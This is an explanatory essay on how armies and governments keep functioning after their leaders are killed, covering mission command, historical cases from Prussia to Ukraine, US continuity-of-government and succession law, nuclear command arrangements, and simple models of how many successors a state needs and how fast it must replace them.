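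Killings can also frighten off recruits. Bergman reports that some Iranian scientists asked to move to civilian work after the attacks of 2010 to 2012, but Iranian media reported that students asked to switch to nuclear subjects after Ahmadi Roshan's death. Israel benefits if people believe the first report and Iran benefits if they believe the second, though both could be true. Scientists who stay may work more slowly, because bodyguards, secret workplaces and the search for informers make it harder to meet colleagues and teach students.

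## How do armed forces keep fighting without their commanders?

Armies expect to lose commanders in battle and prepare for it more thoroughly than a weapons program prepares to lose its chief engineer. A deputy takes over, and if he dies too, command passes to the next most senior person. But whoever takes over mid-battle can't adapt the plan unless he knows its aim. Many armies try to solve this with mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the aim and let them choose the means.

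### From Prussia to the US Army

Prussian reformers began developing this approach after Napoleon routed their army at Jena in 1806. Armies had become too large for one general to oversee, and officers at the front usually understood the fighting better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders, and warned that a general who kept intervening would take on more than he could do.

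The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888, and the approach became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. According to Small Wars Journal, Adolf von Schell, a German captain who spent time at the US Army's infantry school in the 1930s, explained that a German commander received a mission and it was "his problem" how to carry it out.

The German system depended on long training, which taught officers to judge situations in similar ways. An officer could depart from his orders if the situation had fundamentally changed, but not just because he preferred his own plan. Modern admirers sometimes wrongly assume that German generals simply left their subordinates alone.

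The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) centers on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Soldiers two levels below him should be able to remember it without looking at the written order. A company commander should therefore know what both his battalion and the brigade above it are trying to achieve. If he loses contact with his superiors, or if their orders no longer fit the situation, he has a duty to take the initiative and act on that intent.

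### A company at a bridge

Suppose a brigade has to keep the enemy away from a railway junction until reinforcements arrive on Thursday morning. One of its battalions defends the river in front of the junction, and the battalion commander sends a company this (invented) order:

*The brigade must hold the junction until Thursday morning. Our battalion will delay the enemy at the river. Your company will stop him from using the stone bridge. Prepare it for demolition, but keep it standing if you can, because we may need it later.*

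On Tuesday night the company loses its radio link, and its scouts see the enemy building another bridge three miles upstream. If the company commander had only the instruction about the stone bridge, he would keep the whole company there while the enemy went around it. But he also knows why the bridge matters, so he leaves a few engineers to destroy it if the enemy gets close, takes everyone else to block the road from the new crossing, and sends a messenger to the neighboring company. If he dies on the way, his deputy has heard the same order and can continue.

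A shared aim replaces some of the communication a leader would provide. The battalion commander doesn't have to learn about the new crossing, work out a response and send it to the company in time. If an attacker has killed him, the company can still do roughly what he would have wanted. But it can't know everything he knew. Perhaps another battalion was about to attack the crossing, and the company will now get in its way. The US Army therefore tells subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of disrupting the wider operation.

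The American Civil War provides a real case on a larger scale. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded all the Union armies, told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, but left the method to him. Sherman replied that he would also keep that army too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood how his campaign fitted into the overall plan. That November he cut his own telegraph line and marched about 60,000 men across Georgia, out of contact with Grant for roughly a month. His army met little opposition, so the march was an easier test than a cut-off force would usually face.

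The US Army also uses the story of Corporal Alvin York. On October 8, 1918, German fire killed his platoon's lieutenant in the Argonne Forest in France. A sergeant took command and sent another sergeant with 16 men to get behind the German machine guns. Gunfire then killed six of the group and wounded three, which left York in charge of seven men. They came back with 132 prisoners. In Sicily in July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and telephone lines they found, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

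The US Army chose these stories to teach its doctrine, so they are weak evidence of how often such initiative succeeds. The paratroopers' task also suited scattered groups, because almost any attack behind the beaches helped the troops landing there.

### Centralized armies

Stalin's army is a harder test, because he distrusted officers who thought for themselves. In 1937 and 1938 his secret police shot or imprisoned thousands of officers. When Germany invaded in June 1941, his supreme headquarters in Moscow, the Stavka, tried to command the troops directly but kept losing contact with them. Within three weeks the government set up intermediate commands for the northwest, west and southwest, according to *A Viability Analysis of the Stavka VIA Function* (O'Donohue, 1977). *Glavnoe Komandovanie* (Baird, 1980) notes that a number of such commands existed during the war, although people usually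 imagine that Moscow directly commanded the army groups, which the Soviets called fronts.

The Stavka also sent some of its most senior members as representatives to coordinate major operations. Aleksandr Vasilevsky spent 22 of his 34 months as wartime chief of the General Staff in the field. This put decisions closer to the fighting, but it isn't clear that it gave local commanders more freedom. O'Donohue quotes the historian Michael Garder, who thought that the representatives and a lack of reserves left front commanders with rather limited initiative, and Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, who claimed that they had considerable initiative.

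They may be describing different stages of the war. In 1941 many Soviet commanders were too inexperienced to be given much freedom. One new army went into battle less than a month after it was formed, and almost all its regimental commanders had only just been promoted. By the end of 1943 the General Staff trusted field commanders more and had withdrawn nearly all its own officers from the divisions.

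Even Stalin's government had to move some authority away from Moscow to fight effectively. If Moscow had stopped sending orders, its senior representatives outside the capital would still have known the overall plan. But their authority came from Stalin, and nobody knows whether front commanders would have obeyed them without him.

Hitler, by contrast, took more and more decisions away from his generals. On June 6, 1944, the day the Allies landed in Normandy, two armored divisions stationed within reach of the beaches could not move without his permission. He slept late, and his headquarters released them only that afternoon. Allied aircraft would have slowed the divisions anyway, but his being asleep held them back for several hours, much as his death would have.

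### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Saddam Hussein punished initiative more consistently. During the war with Iran in the 1980s, he executed commanders whose troops had retreated. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave his generals more freedom and the army performed better, but once the war ended he again treated capable officers as possible plotters.

In February 1991, after more than five weeks of bombing, the headquarters of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, could still order several divisions to turn and face the American attack from the west. The divisions obeyed, so the bombing had not cut them off completely. Once in position, though, many units fought where they stood and seldom tried to maneuver or counterattack, even when the Americans came from an unexpected direction. Better American tanks and control of the air probably explain most of the defeat, but the Iraqis' passivity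 made it worse.

In 2003 Republican Guard commanders needed approval from Baghdad to move their troops, and Saddam discouraged neighboring units from communicating because he feared a coup. On April 2 General Raad al-Hamdani, who commanded a Guard corps south of the capital, warned that the main American force was coming through the gap near Karbala. The defense minister passed on Saddam's view that this was a deception and that the real attack would come from Jordan. American troops crossed the Euphrates the same day and were in Baghdad within a week. Much of this account comes from Iraqi generals interviewed by American researchers after the war, who had reason to blame Saddam, but captured documents support much of what they said.

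Saddam was alive throughout the invasion, but his army was nearly paralyzed because its officers would not act without orders and the orders they received were wrong. An attacker might therefore gain little by killing such a leader, and could even free his generals to fight better. The irregular fighters who attacked American supply columns in southern Iraq needed much less direction, and they caused the invaders more trouble than many regular divisions did.

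### Russian generals killed in Ukraine

Russia lost an unusual number of generals in the first months of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainian officials claimed about twelve by early May 2022. That month the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told senators the number was between eight and ten. By the end of June, Russian officials or media had confirmed only four, one of them a retired general shot down while flying an attack aircraft.

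All these figures have problems, partly because Ukraine benefited from announcing deaths and Russia benefited from hiding them. In March 2022 Ukraine claimed to have killed Andrei Mordvichev, the commander of an army, but he soon appeared alive on video, and in 2025 he became commander in chief of Russia's ground forces. By the end of 2025 Russian sources had confirmed about a dozen deaths. These included generals killed by bombs in or near Moscow, so the total for the war doesn't measure how many commanders Russia lost at the front.

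Russia's centralized way of fighting probably helped expose its generals to attack. Russian sergeants and junior officers have less authority than American ones, and radios often failed early in the war, so generals went forward to restart stalled columns themselves. An army that relies on mission command has less need to send generals forward.

The commanders' deaths did not stop the Russian army. It retreated from around Kyiv in the spring of 2022, but supply problems, a poor plan and strong Ukrainian resistance explain that better than the deaths do. It then moved its main effort to the east and took the cities of Sievierodonetsk and Lysychansk that summer, after most of the commanders had died. The deaths may well have made operations slower and less coordinated, but that effect is difficult to separate from those of the army's other problems.

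### Ukraine in the first days

Ukrainian units had to act with incomplete orders from the start. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which served the Ukrainian military. Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commanded the defense of Kyiv, divided the area into sectors and let local commanders make tactical decisions without asking headquarters.

In early March a Russian column reached Voznesensk, a southern town with a bridge on the way to a nuclear power station. Residents blocked streets, soldiers blew up the bridge, and volunteers phoned Ukrainian artillery to report Russian positions. The Russians withdrew after about a day. The volunteers needed little direction because everyone understood the aim, but they also had the support of regular paratroopers and artillery.

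In the city of Kherson, by contrast, most regular troops had already withdrawn when lightly armed volunteers tried to stop Russian armored vehicles in a park on March 1. The Russians killed many of them and controlled the city the next day. The volunteers in Kherson showed as much initiative as those in Voznesensk, but nobody was there to provide artillery or reinforcements.

Ukraine's government and high command survived, so its early success shows what local units can do with a working leadership rather than without one. The army as a whole did not permanently adopt mission command. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Brigade, publicly asked to resign in protest at what he considered stupid tasks from his superiors.

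### Do armies practice what they profess?

American officers have similar complaints. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* reports that General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of the Army's training and doctrine, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere." Senior leaders thought years of mandatory training had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead. Student research projects at the Army War College also identified excessive bureaucracy on home bases as an obstacle, according to War Room, the college's online journal.

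In 2002 Leonard Wong, a researcher at the college, found that company commanders had 256 training days a year but 297 days' worth of required training. Officers in that position spend their time deciding which requirements to ignore and get little practice in planning anything themselves. The defense scholar Eitan Shamir later compared the American, British and Israeli armies and found that all three had struggled to put their doctrine of mission command into practice.

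A written doctrine is therefore weak evidence that an army would keep fighting well without its leaders. Better evidence would be whether junior officers regularly make decisions in exercises, and what happens to them when a reasonable decision turns out badly.

### What local units can't do

Even well-trained units can't replace a high command. The US Army advises tighter central control for operations that depend on close timing between units, such as river crossings and helicopter assaults. Moving reserves across a country is even harder without a high command. According to figures quoted by O'Donohue, the Soviet high command sent 55 rifle divisions and 30 tank brigades toward Stalingrad between July 23 and October 1, 1942. The commanders in the city could ask for those troops, but only someone with authority over the whole front could decide that Stalingrad needed them most and take them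 from the reserves.

Local initiative can also widen a war. In September 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway, blamed the Chinese and began to conquer the region, although the cabinet in Tokyo wanted to contain the fighting. Iran's mosaic defense may have caused a smaller problem of this kind in 2026, when a drone hit Oman, a friendly country. Advance authority to use nuclear weapons carries the same risk, with far worse possible consequences.

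Local units also can't agree to a general ceasefire. A company commander can stop his own soldiers from firing, but he can't make promises for other units. His soldiers may also refuse to believe that a war is over. In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders to keep fighting and never surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing Japan's surrender as enemy tricks, and he and his companions killed about thirty islanders over the following decades. He gave up only in March 1974, when his former commander traveled to the island and read him an order to stop.

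## How do governments prepare to survive the loss of their leaders?

Units that can fight alone still need someone with the authority to move reserves between fronts and end the war. Continuity of government is the set of laws, people, sites and communications that a state keeps ready so that someone always has this authority. The American arrangements are the best documented, partly because private researchers have spent more than twenty years looking for gaps in them.

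### The American line of succession

If the U.S. president dies, the vice president becomes president for the rest of the term. If there is no vice president, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 gives the president's powers to the speaker of the House of Representatives. The president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, is next, followed by the 15 cabinet secretaries in the order Congress created their departments. The line of succession therefore has 18 people, minus any who don't meet the constitutional requirements for president. Nobody below the vice president has ever had to act as president.

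The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, covers a president who is alive but unable to do the job. He can hand over his powers himself, or the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable. If he says he has recovered and they disagree, Congress has 21 days to decide, and he gets his powers back unless two thirds of each house vote against him. The amendment doesn't define "unable", so it could presumably cover a captured president as well as a sick one.

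Officials didn't use the Twenty-fifth Amendment when a gunman wounded President Ronald Reagan in March 1981. White House staff drafted the papers to transfer power to the vice president, who was on a flight from Texas, but nobody signed them. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House and wrongly described himself as next in line after the vice president. This confusion arose while all the successors were alive and reachable, and it could easily be worse after a large attack.

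Most of the president's successors attend the same ceremonies, so one cabinet member usually stays at a secret location during the State of the Union address. Reuters' *Who takes charge if the US president is incapacitated?* (2026) explains that naming this "designated survivor" is a custom, not a legal requirement. On April 25, 2026, a gunman attacked the White House Correspondents' Association dinner at a Washington hotel. The president, the vice president, the speaker and the secretaries of state, treasury and defense were there, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Security concerns rise after Washington shooting* (2026), and the White House had not named a designated survivor.

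The president's press secretary said there had been no need to name a designated survivor because several cabinet members were away for personal reasons, according to Deccan Herald's *Designated survivor*. Ornstein and Marshall write in *Our Perilous Succession Process* that the only successor absent was the president pro tempore, who was 92. The White House was probably in a better position to know. But even if it was right, the absent cabinet members would have survived by luck, and they were not waiting at a secure site with military aides and communications. The press secretary also said that officials would discuss whether the president and vice president should attend the same public events, according to Business Standard's *White House to review president's security; spotlight on line of succession*. Poland limited who may fly together only after it lost a president and the heads of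 its armed forces.

### Alternate sites and essential functions

During the Cold War, the United States built bunkers for its leaders outside Washington, such as those at Mount Weather in Virginia and Raven Rock in Pennsylvania. It also built one for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, but gave it up after a newspaper revealed it in 1992. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government sent a rotating group of 75 to 150 officials to live and work at two secure sites.

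Agencies move emergency staff to alternate sites according to four readiness levels. At level 4, the normal one, officials work in their usual offices. At level 3, agencies test the equipment at their alternate sites and track the location of their leaders and successors each day. At level 2, they send half to three quarters of their emergency staff to those sites, and at level 1 they send all of them.

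Presidential Policy Directive 40, which President Barack Obama issued in July 2016, lists eight "national essential functions" that the government must keep performing in any emergency. They include preserving constitutional government, providing visible leadership, defending the country, dealing with foreign governments and stabilizing the economy. Each agency works out which of its tasks support these functions and prepares to resume the most important ones within 12 hours. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, FEMA (2020), also directs agencies to plan for devolution, which means handing a headquarters' work to staff somewhere else if nobody at headquarters can do it. Devolution lets the work continue even if an agency loses the building or city where its leader and all the deputies work.

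The policy has been changing since 2025. On January 19, 2025, his last full day in office, President Joe Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy that presumably replaced Obama's. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), which he signed the same day, refers to a "Restricted Principals Committee" described in the new policy. Two months later, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), which ordered a review of all continuity policies within 180 days. The order criticized the lists of essential functions as bureaucratic and complicated and gave the homeland security secretary a year to propose changes. It also called for a national resilience strategy within 90 days, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out about a year late, in June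 2026. The results of the continuity review don't seem to be public, so Obama's eight functions may no longer be in force.

### What happens if many successors claim the presidency, or none can?

In 2002 two Washington research institutes, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, set up a private Continuity of Government Commission to study what a catastrophic attack would do to the presidency, Congress and the Supreme Court. The commission's *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009) opens with a hypothetical attack in which an airliner hits the Capitol during the State of the Union address.

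At first, the secretary of agriculture, the designated survivor, is the only successor anyone can find. He hesitates for more than an hour because the president may still be alive, then resigns from the cabinet and takes the oath, as the law requires. By the next day, it is clear that the speaker has survived and is well enough to serve, despite painful injuries. The 1947 act lets a speaker displace, or "bump", a cabinet member who is acting as president, so the speaker resigns from Congress and becomes the country's third president in fifteen hours.

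The injured president wakes up two days later, takes back his powers, and soon falls into a coma. By then the speaker and the secretary of agriculture have given up the offices that put them in the line of succession, and the vice president and the rest of the cabinet are dead. It is unclear whether an undersecretary running the State Department qualifies. A handful of surviving representatives could elect a new speaker, and newly appointed senators could elect a new president pro tempore, so each group has a reason to act first. The scenario is contrived but a useful test, because every step follows from existing law or from a real dispute about what the law means.

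The House is harder to rebuild than the Senate. In most states the governor can appoint a temporary senator, but the Constitution allows only elections to fill House seats, and the Continuity of Government Commission found that special elections took about four months on average. The House needs a majority of its members, normally 218 of 435, to do business. The commission's first report, *Preserving Our Institutions*, warns that after mass deaths the House might be unable to meet, or a few survivors might claim to be the whole House. In the airliner story, a rule that counts only members who are alive and able to attend would let three people form a quorum. The commission also found no good way to replace members who were alive but too sick to work, for example after a biological attack.

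Congress has dealt with part of this problem. A 2005 law requires special elections within 49 days if the speaker announces more than 100 vacancies. The speaker also keeps a secret list of members who can temporarily take over as speaker. The House first needed that list in October 2023, after voting out its speaker. But 49 days is a long time to go without a legislature in a war, and the commission wanted a constitutional amendment allowing temporary appointments. The House rejected such an amendment in 2004 by 353 to 63, largely because many members thought only elected people should serve in it. In *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress* (2022), Donna Shalala, who co-chaired the commission when it resumed work years later, still called mass vacancies in the House the "core problem".

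Another problem is that all the successors are based in Washington. In 2009 the Continuity of Government Commission proposed a shorter line of the vice president, four senior cabinet members and four or five new officials who would live elsewhere. After resuming work, the commission recommended a line of only cabinet members, according to the Election Law Blog. This simpler line would settle who is in charge more quickly but leave most of the successors in one city.

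Removing congressional leaders from the line of succession would also end a legal dispute. The Constitution allows Congress to name an "officer" as successor, and some scholars think this means only executive branch officials. If they are right, a secretary of state could argue that he outranks a speaker who has just taken the oath. Ornstein (2026), in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt with the Continuity Gaps*, adds that a speaker could use the bumping rule to blackmail an acting president. Ornstein helped found the commission and is likely to stress the gaps, but Congress has left the main ones open. In an emergency the armed forces might have to choose which claimant to obey, and their choice could matter more than the law, as it did in Rwanda in 1994.

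### Nuclear decapitation

Military planners have studied decapitation most closely for nuclear war, where an attack on the leadership could take less than half an hour. In his 1981 article *Nuclear Decapitation*, the political scientist John Steinbruner argued that the command system was much easier to destroy than the weapons. The United States had thousands of strategic warheads, many on submarines that the Soviet Union couldn't find. But these forces depended on a small number of command posts and communications sites, and Steinbruner estimated that about 50 Soviet warheads would probably be enough to prevent anyone from directing them coherently.

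He thought such an attack would be dangerous for the Soviet Union, because the crews of surviving submarines and bombers might still retaliate and nobody could coordinate them, negotiate for them or order them to stop. He worried most that each side, knowing its own command was fragile, would be under pressure in a crisis to fire first, while it could still give orders. Most analysts missed this danger because they counted how many missiles would survive an attack.

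In a study of Soviet-American relations, Hermann describes a growing recognition in the early and mid-1980s that even sabotage or jamming might disrupt the command of nuclear forces in a crisis. The United States had already tried several remedies, including backup communications and alternative command posts, which Blair traces over three decades in *Strategic Command and Control*. From February 1961 to July 1990, the Air Force always kept an aircraft in the air carrying a general and a battle staff who were ready to take over if the main headquarters was destroyed.

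Presidents also used pre-delegation. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. His successors kept a version of this policy for years, and the public learned the details only decades later. It's not known whether any American commander has such authority today.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes the same instructions by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister's options are reportedly to order retaliation, to order no retaliation, to have the submarine join an ally such as the United States, or to let the commander decide. When the prime minister leaves office,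 officials destroy the letters unread.

An enemy can't count on preventing retaliation by killing the prime minister, because the letters of instruction to submarine commanders are secret. But the prime minister has to write them before knowing who attacked or what is left to defend. A commander who stops receiving messages also has to work out whether his government is gone. His checks are said to include listening for BBC Radio 4, though from underwater he might not be able to tell a failed transmitter from a destroyed country.

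The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, operational from 1985. Most of what is known about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, and from Western researchers who interviewed him and his colleagues. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation. If they detected an attack and the General Staff had stopped communicating, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. These officers could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

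According to Yarynich, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but rejected it, and the officers in the bunker made the final decision. His account contradicts the common description of Perimeter as a doomsday machine that would fire automatically. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service, but how it works now is secret.

### How surviving decapitation can make an accidental war more likely

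A state wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever its lawful leaders order their use and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because most ways of achieving one goal make the other harder. A lock that requires a code from the president stops a rogue officer, but it makes the weapon useless if everyone with the code is dead. Giving the code to more people, or leaving out the lock, protects against decapitation but increases the number of people who could start a war.

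Suppose a government gives launch authority to ten commanders, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of using it by mistake or without good reason. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 1,000 each year, or roughly 4 percent over forty years. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The government runs this risk every year, but delegating the authority protects it only if an enemy tries to kill its leaders.

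On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, calmed him down. Other crew members remembered events differently. In either case, a few exhausted men had to decide whether to use the torpedo, and they could not ask anyone whether war had begun.

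Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who trusts the system to retaliate after his death doesn't have to launch on a radar warning that may be false. This is a good argument, and it also applies to British submarines. It is less convincing for a country with few secure weapons, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that steps such a country takes to protect its arsenal could lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear war. Under North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear weapons, for example, the country's nuclear forces will strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command. The law may be meant mainly to deter attempts to kill the country's leader, but if the forces do work that way, a broken communications link during a crisis could be extremely dangerous.

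### Britain, Russia and China

Britain has no legal line of succession for its prime minister. The monarch appoints whoever is most likely to have the support of the House of Commons, so in practice the governing party usually chooses. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with COVID-19 in April 2020, Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab stood in for him because Johnson had asked him to. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed a Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher and much of her cabinet were staying. The bomb killed five people but none of the cabinet, so the attack did not test how quickly the survivors could agree on a new leader.

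This flexibility means an attacker can't defeat the system by killing everyone on a list. The Commons also needs only 40 of its 650 members for a vote, so it would be much harder to disable than the American House. But if the leading candidates were dead, it could take days to agree on a prime minister, whereas a fixed line of succession determines the new leader immediately. During the Cold War, Britain also planned for the case where no national government survived. The plan was to divide the country into about a dozen regions, each under a commissioner with nearly complete powers of government.

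Russia's constitution names only one successor, the prime minister, who serves as acting president until an election is held within three months. It doesn't say who takes over if the president and prime minister both die. Dong-A Ilbo reports that the Soviet Union is believed to have had a secret designated survivor system from the 1950s, but whether Russia has one now is unknown.

China's constitution provides for replacing the state president, but most of the power lies with the head of the Communist Party and the chairman of the commission that controls the armed forces. One man usually holds all three posts. The party's Central Committee formally elects the party leader, but China has published no order of succession for an emergency, and little is known about who could authorize the use of nuclear weapons if the leader died suddenly.

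When Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his chosen successor was Hua Guofeng, but Mao's widow and three allies also wanted power. Within a month, Hua and the commander of the leaders' bodyguards had arrested all four, and Hua became party chairman. He had lost most of his power by the end of 1978. In a one-party state, a small group with loyal troops can settle a succession quickly, but a rival group could do the same. Secrecy about the succession makes it harder for an enemy to know whom to attack, but it may also leave officials outside the capital unsure whom to obey. Khamenei tried to avoid this problem in Iran by naming four layers of successors in advance.

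### What the plans take for granted

All these arrangements work best after an attack that everyone can recognize. Officials raise the readiness level when they see a threat, Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, and a British commander opens his letter when his country seems to have been destroyed. If leaders died one at a time over several months, apparently from accidents or illnesses, each death would lead to an ordinary succession, and there might be no obvious moment to begin emergency measures.

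Successors also need to be able to give orders and have them carried out. On September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners. The official inquiry found that air defense officers received the order but didn't pass it on to their pilots because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Other fighters took off from a base near Washington with permission to fire after the Secret Service contacted their unit directly. The military's air defense commanders didn't know about them. The two groups of pilots flew over the same city under different orders, even though the president and vice president were both alive and the telephones mostly worked.

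Finally, successors have to prove who they are. Few officers would recognize the secretary of agriculture's voice on the telephone, so they would depend on codes and other officials to confirm that he was the secretary and that everyone ahead of him was dead or unable to serve. The president carries a card with codes that identify him to the military if he orders a nuclear strike. After Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes, and FBI agents reportedly took the card as evidence along with his other belongings.

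## How many people would have to be removed, and how quickly?

The American line of succession has 18 people, and Khamenei named four layers of successors for Iran's top posts. Whether such lists are long enough depends on how many successors an attacker can reach and how fast the organization can find more. Nobody has measured either well enough to make a forecast, but three simple models can show which facts matter most. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

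### How long does a line of succession need to be?

Suppose a state has a ranked list of *n* people who could lead it, and an attacker has probability *p* of removing each of them. If the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, the chance of removing all of them is pⁿ.

An attacker with a 90 percent chance of removing each person has a 59 percent chance of removing all five people on a list. If the list has 18 people, the chance of removing all of them falls to 15 percent.

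Now suppose the attacker tries this against twenty such states at once. His chance of removing all 100 people is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. To have even a 50 percent chance, he would need a 99.3 percent success rate against each person. But at 90 percent, about twelve of the twenty states would still lose their whole line of succession on average, so much of the outcome depends on what the other eight could do.

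These results assume that each person's chance of surviving is independent of the others', which is the least realistic assumption in the model. The deputies on the Smolensk flight were on the same plane, so their chances were not independent. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-cause failures like this one can defeat the purpose of having backups. The nuclear industry has studied such failures since the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that when something is wrong at a plant, a greater potential for common-cause failure often adds substantially to the risk.

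Let *c* be the probability that a single event removes everybody. If that event doesn't happen, the attacker has to reach people one by one as before, so his total chance is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

For the twenty states, a common cause with a probability *c* of only 1 percent raises the chance of losing all 100 people from 0.00003 to about 0.01, almost 400 times higher. Naming more successors barely reduces that chance, because it can never fall below *c*. Keeping successors apart or giving them different communications equipment lowers *c* itself.

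A shared weakness can be a common cause even when the targets are too scattered for one bomb, as the leaders of twenty states probably would be. Hezbollah, for example, gave thousands of its members pagers that had been sabotaged. Uncertainty about the attacker's skill has a similar effect. Suppose his chance of removing any one person (*p*) is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but his chance of removing all 100 people is now about 18 percent, because a highly skilled attacker would be highly skilled against everyone.

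Dependence can also help the defenders. If the first death sends the other four successors into shelters and cuts the attacker's chance of removing each of them to 0.5, the attacker removes all five only about 6 percent of the time. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to strike everyone at once.

The model leaves out anyone who isn't on the list, but Britain has no list, and a parliament or an army can choose someone nobody had named in advance. The model also counts any survivor as a working leader, although a junior minister might not be able to prove that he is now in charge. It doesn't account for time either, which matters if the attacker can attack again.

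### Removal against replacement

If a leader lasts *H* days on average before an attacker removes him, and the organization needs *R* days on average to replace him, the post is empty for this share of the time in the long run:

R / (H + R)

If each leader lasts 30 days, a post is empty 9 percent of the time when replacement takes three days and 50 percent when it takes 30, which matches the earlier figures. To keep a post empty 90 percent of the time when replacement takes only three days, the attacker would have to remove each new leader within about eight hours of appointment.

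A post that is empty 9 percent of the time can be a serious problem because many decisions need several people. If five posts are each filled 91 percent of the time, independently of each other, all five are filled only 62 percent of the time. When replacement takes 30 days, all five are filled only 3 percent of the time. If any one of the five could decide alone, the organization would almost never lack a decision-maker at the 9 percent vacancy rate, and would lack one only about 3 percent of the time with 30-day replacement.

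The long-run share is little help in judging a single attack, whose effect depends on how long the first gap lasts. Suppose an attacker empties all five posts on the same day, and the time to replace each leader follows an exponential distribution (the usual simple assumption) with an average of three days. On average, the first replacement arrives after about 14 hours and the last after about a week. The attacker therefore has only one short period in which to exploit the surprise.

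In a long campaign, the attacker has to keep finding people who know they are being hunted, while the organization keeps using up successors. If each leader lasts 30 days and takes three days to replace, the organization needs eleven new leaders a year for every post, so a list of five successors would last less than six months unless somebody keeps adding to it. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence* makes a related point about police work. A criminal network takes time to settle into a new pattern after an attack, and if the police can strike again before then, they can treat the network as if it never adapts.

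Replacements may also be worse than the people they replace. Suppose an organization can fill a post in three days with someone 70 percent as effective as the old leader, or in ten days with someone 95 percent as effective. If each leader lasts 30 days, the organization gets about 64 percent of the original performance over time from the quick choice and about 71 percent from the slow one. The slow choice is better in this case, unless the organization is under attack and can't wait ten days for a leader.

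Replacements are not necessarily worse than the people they replace. Jones and Olken found that economic growth was about as likely to rise as to fall after a national leader's death. Scientists seem harder to replace, since the German departments Waldinger studied were still publishing less long after losing staff.

### Where do new leaders come from?

The vacancy formula takes the supply of successors for granted. Gutfraind (2008), in *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model*, includes it by following two numbers, the leaders *L* and the foot soldiers *F*. Foot soldiers become leaders through training and experience, and a stronger organization attracts more recruits. With one letter changed to avoid confusion with *p* above, his equations are

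dL/dt = aF − dL − b

dF/dt = r(mL + F) − dF − k

The left sides are the rates at which each number changes. Here *a* is the rate of promotion, *r* the rate of recruitment, *d* the share who quit or drift away, and *m* how many foot soldiers one leader is worth. The government removes *b* leaders and *k* foot soldiers per year. Gutfraind shows that an organization just above a sharp threshold recovers and grows, while one just below it collapses, even if the two look almost the same at the start.

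Suppose a group starts with 100 leaders and 1,000 foot soldiers, and *a* = 0.08, *r* = 0.2, *d* = 0.2 and *m* = 5. If the government removes only leaders, the threshold is 100 a year, as many as the group has at the start. At 90 a year, the number of leaders falls to about 54 after four years and then climbs, passing 100 in the ninth year. For most of that time the government would think it was winning. At 110 a year, the group runs out of leaders after a little more than three years, although it still has over 1,100 foot soldiers.

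Gutfraind draws a similar conclusion in general terms from a model. An organization will collapse if its strength and its pool of foot soldiers are both shrinking, but a fall in its strength and number of leaders is often temporary. He did not fit the model to data. He also assumed that there are always enough willing recruits, which makes organizations look harder to destroy, and that killing leaders doesn't anger people into joining, which makes them look easier to destroy.

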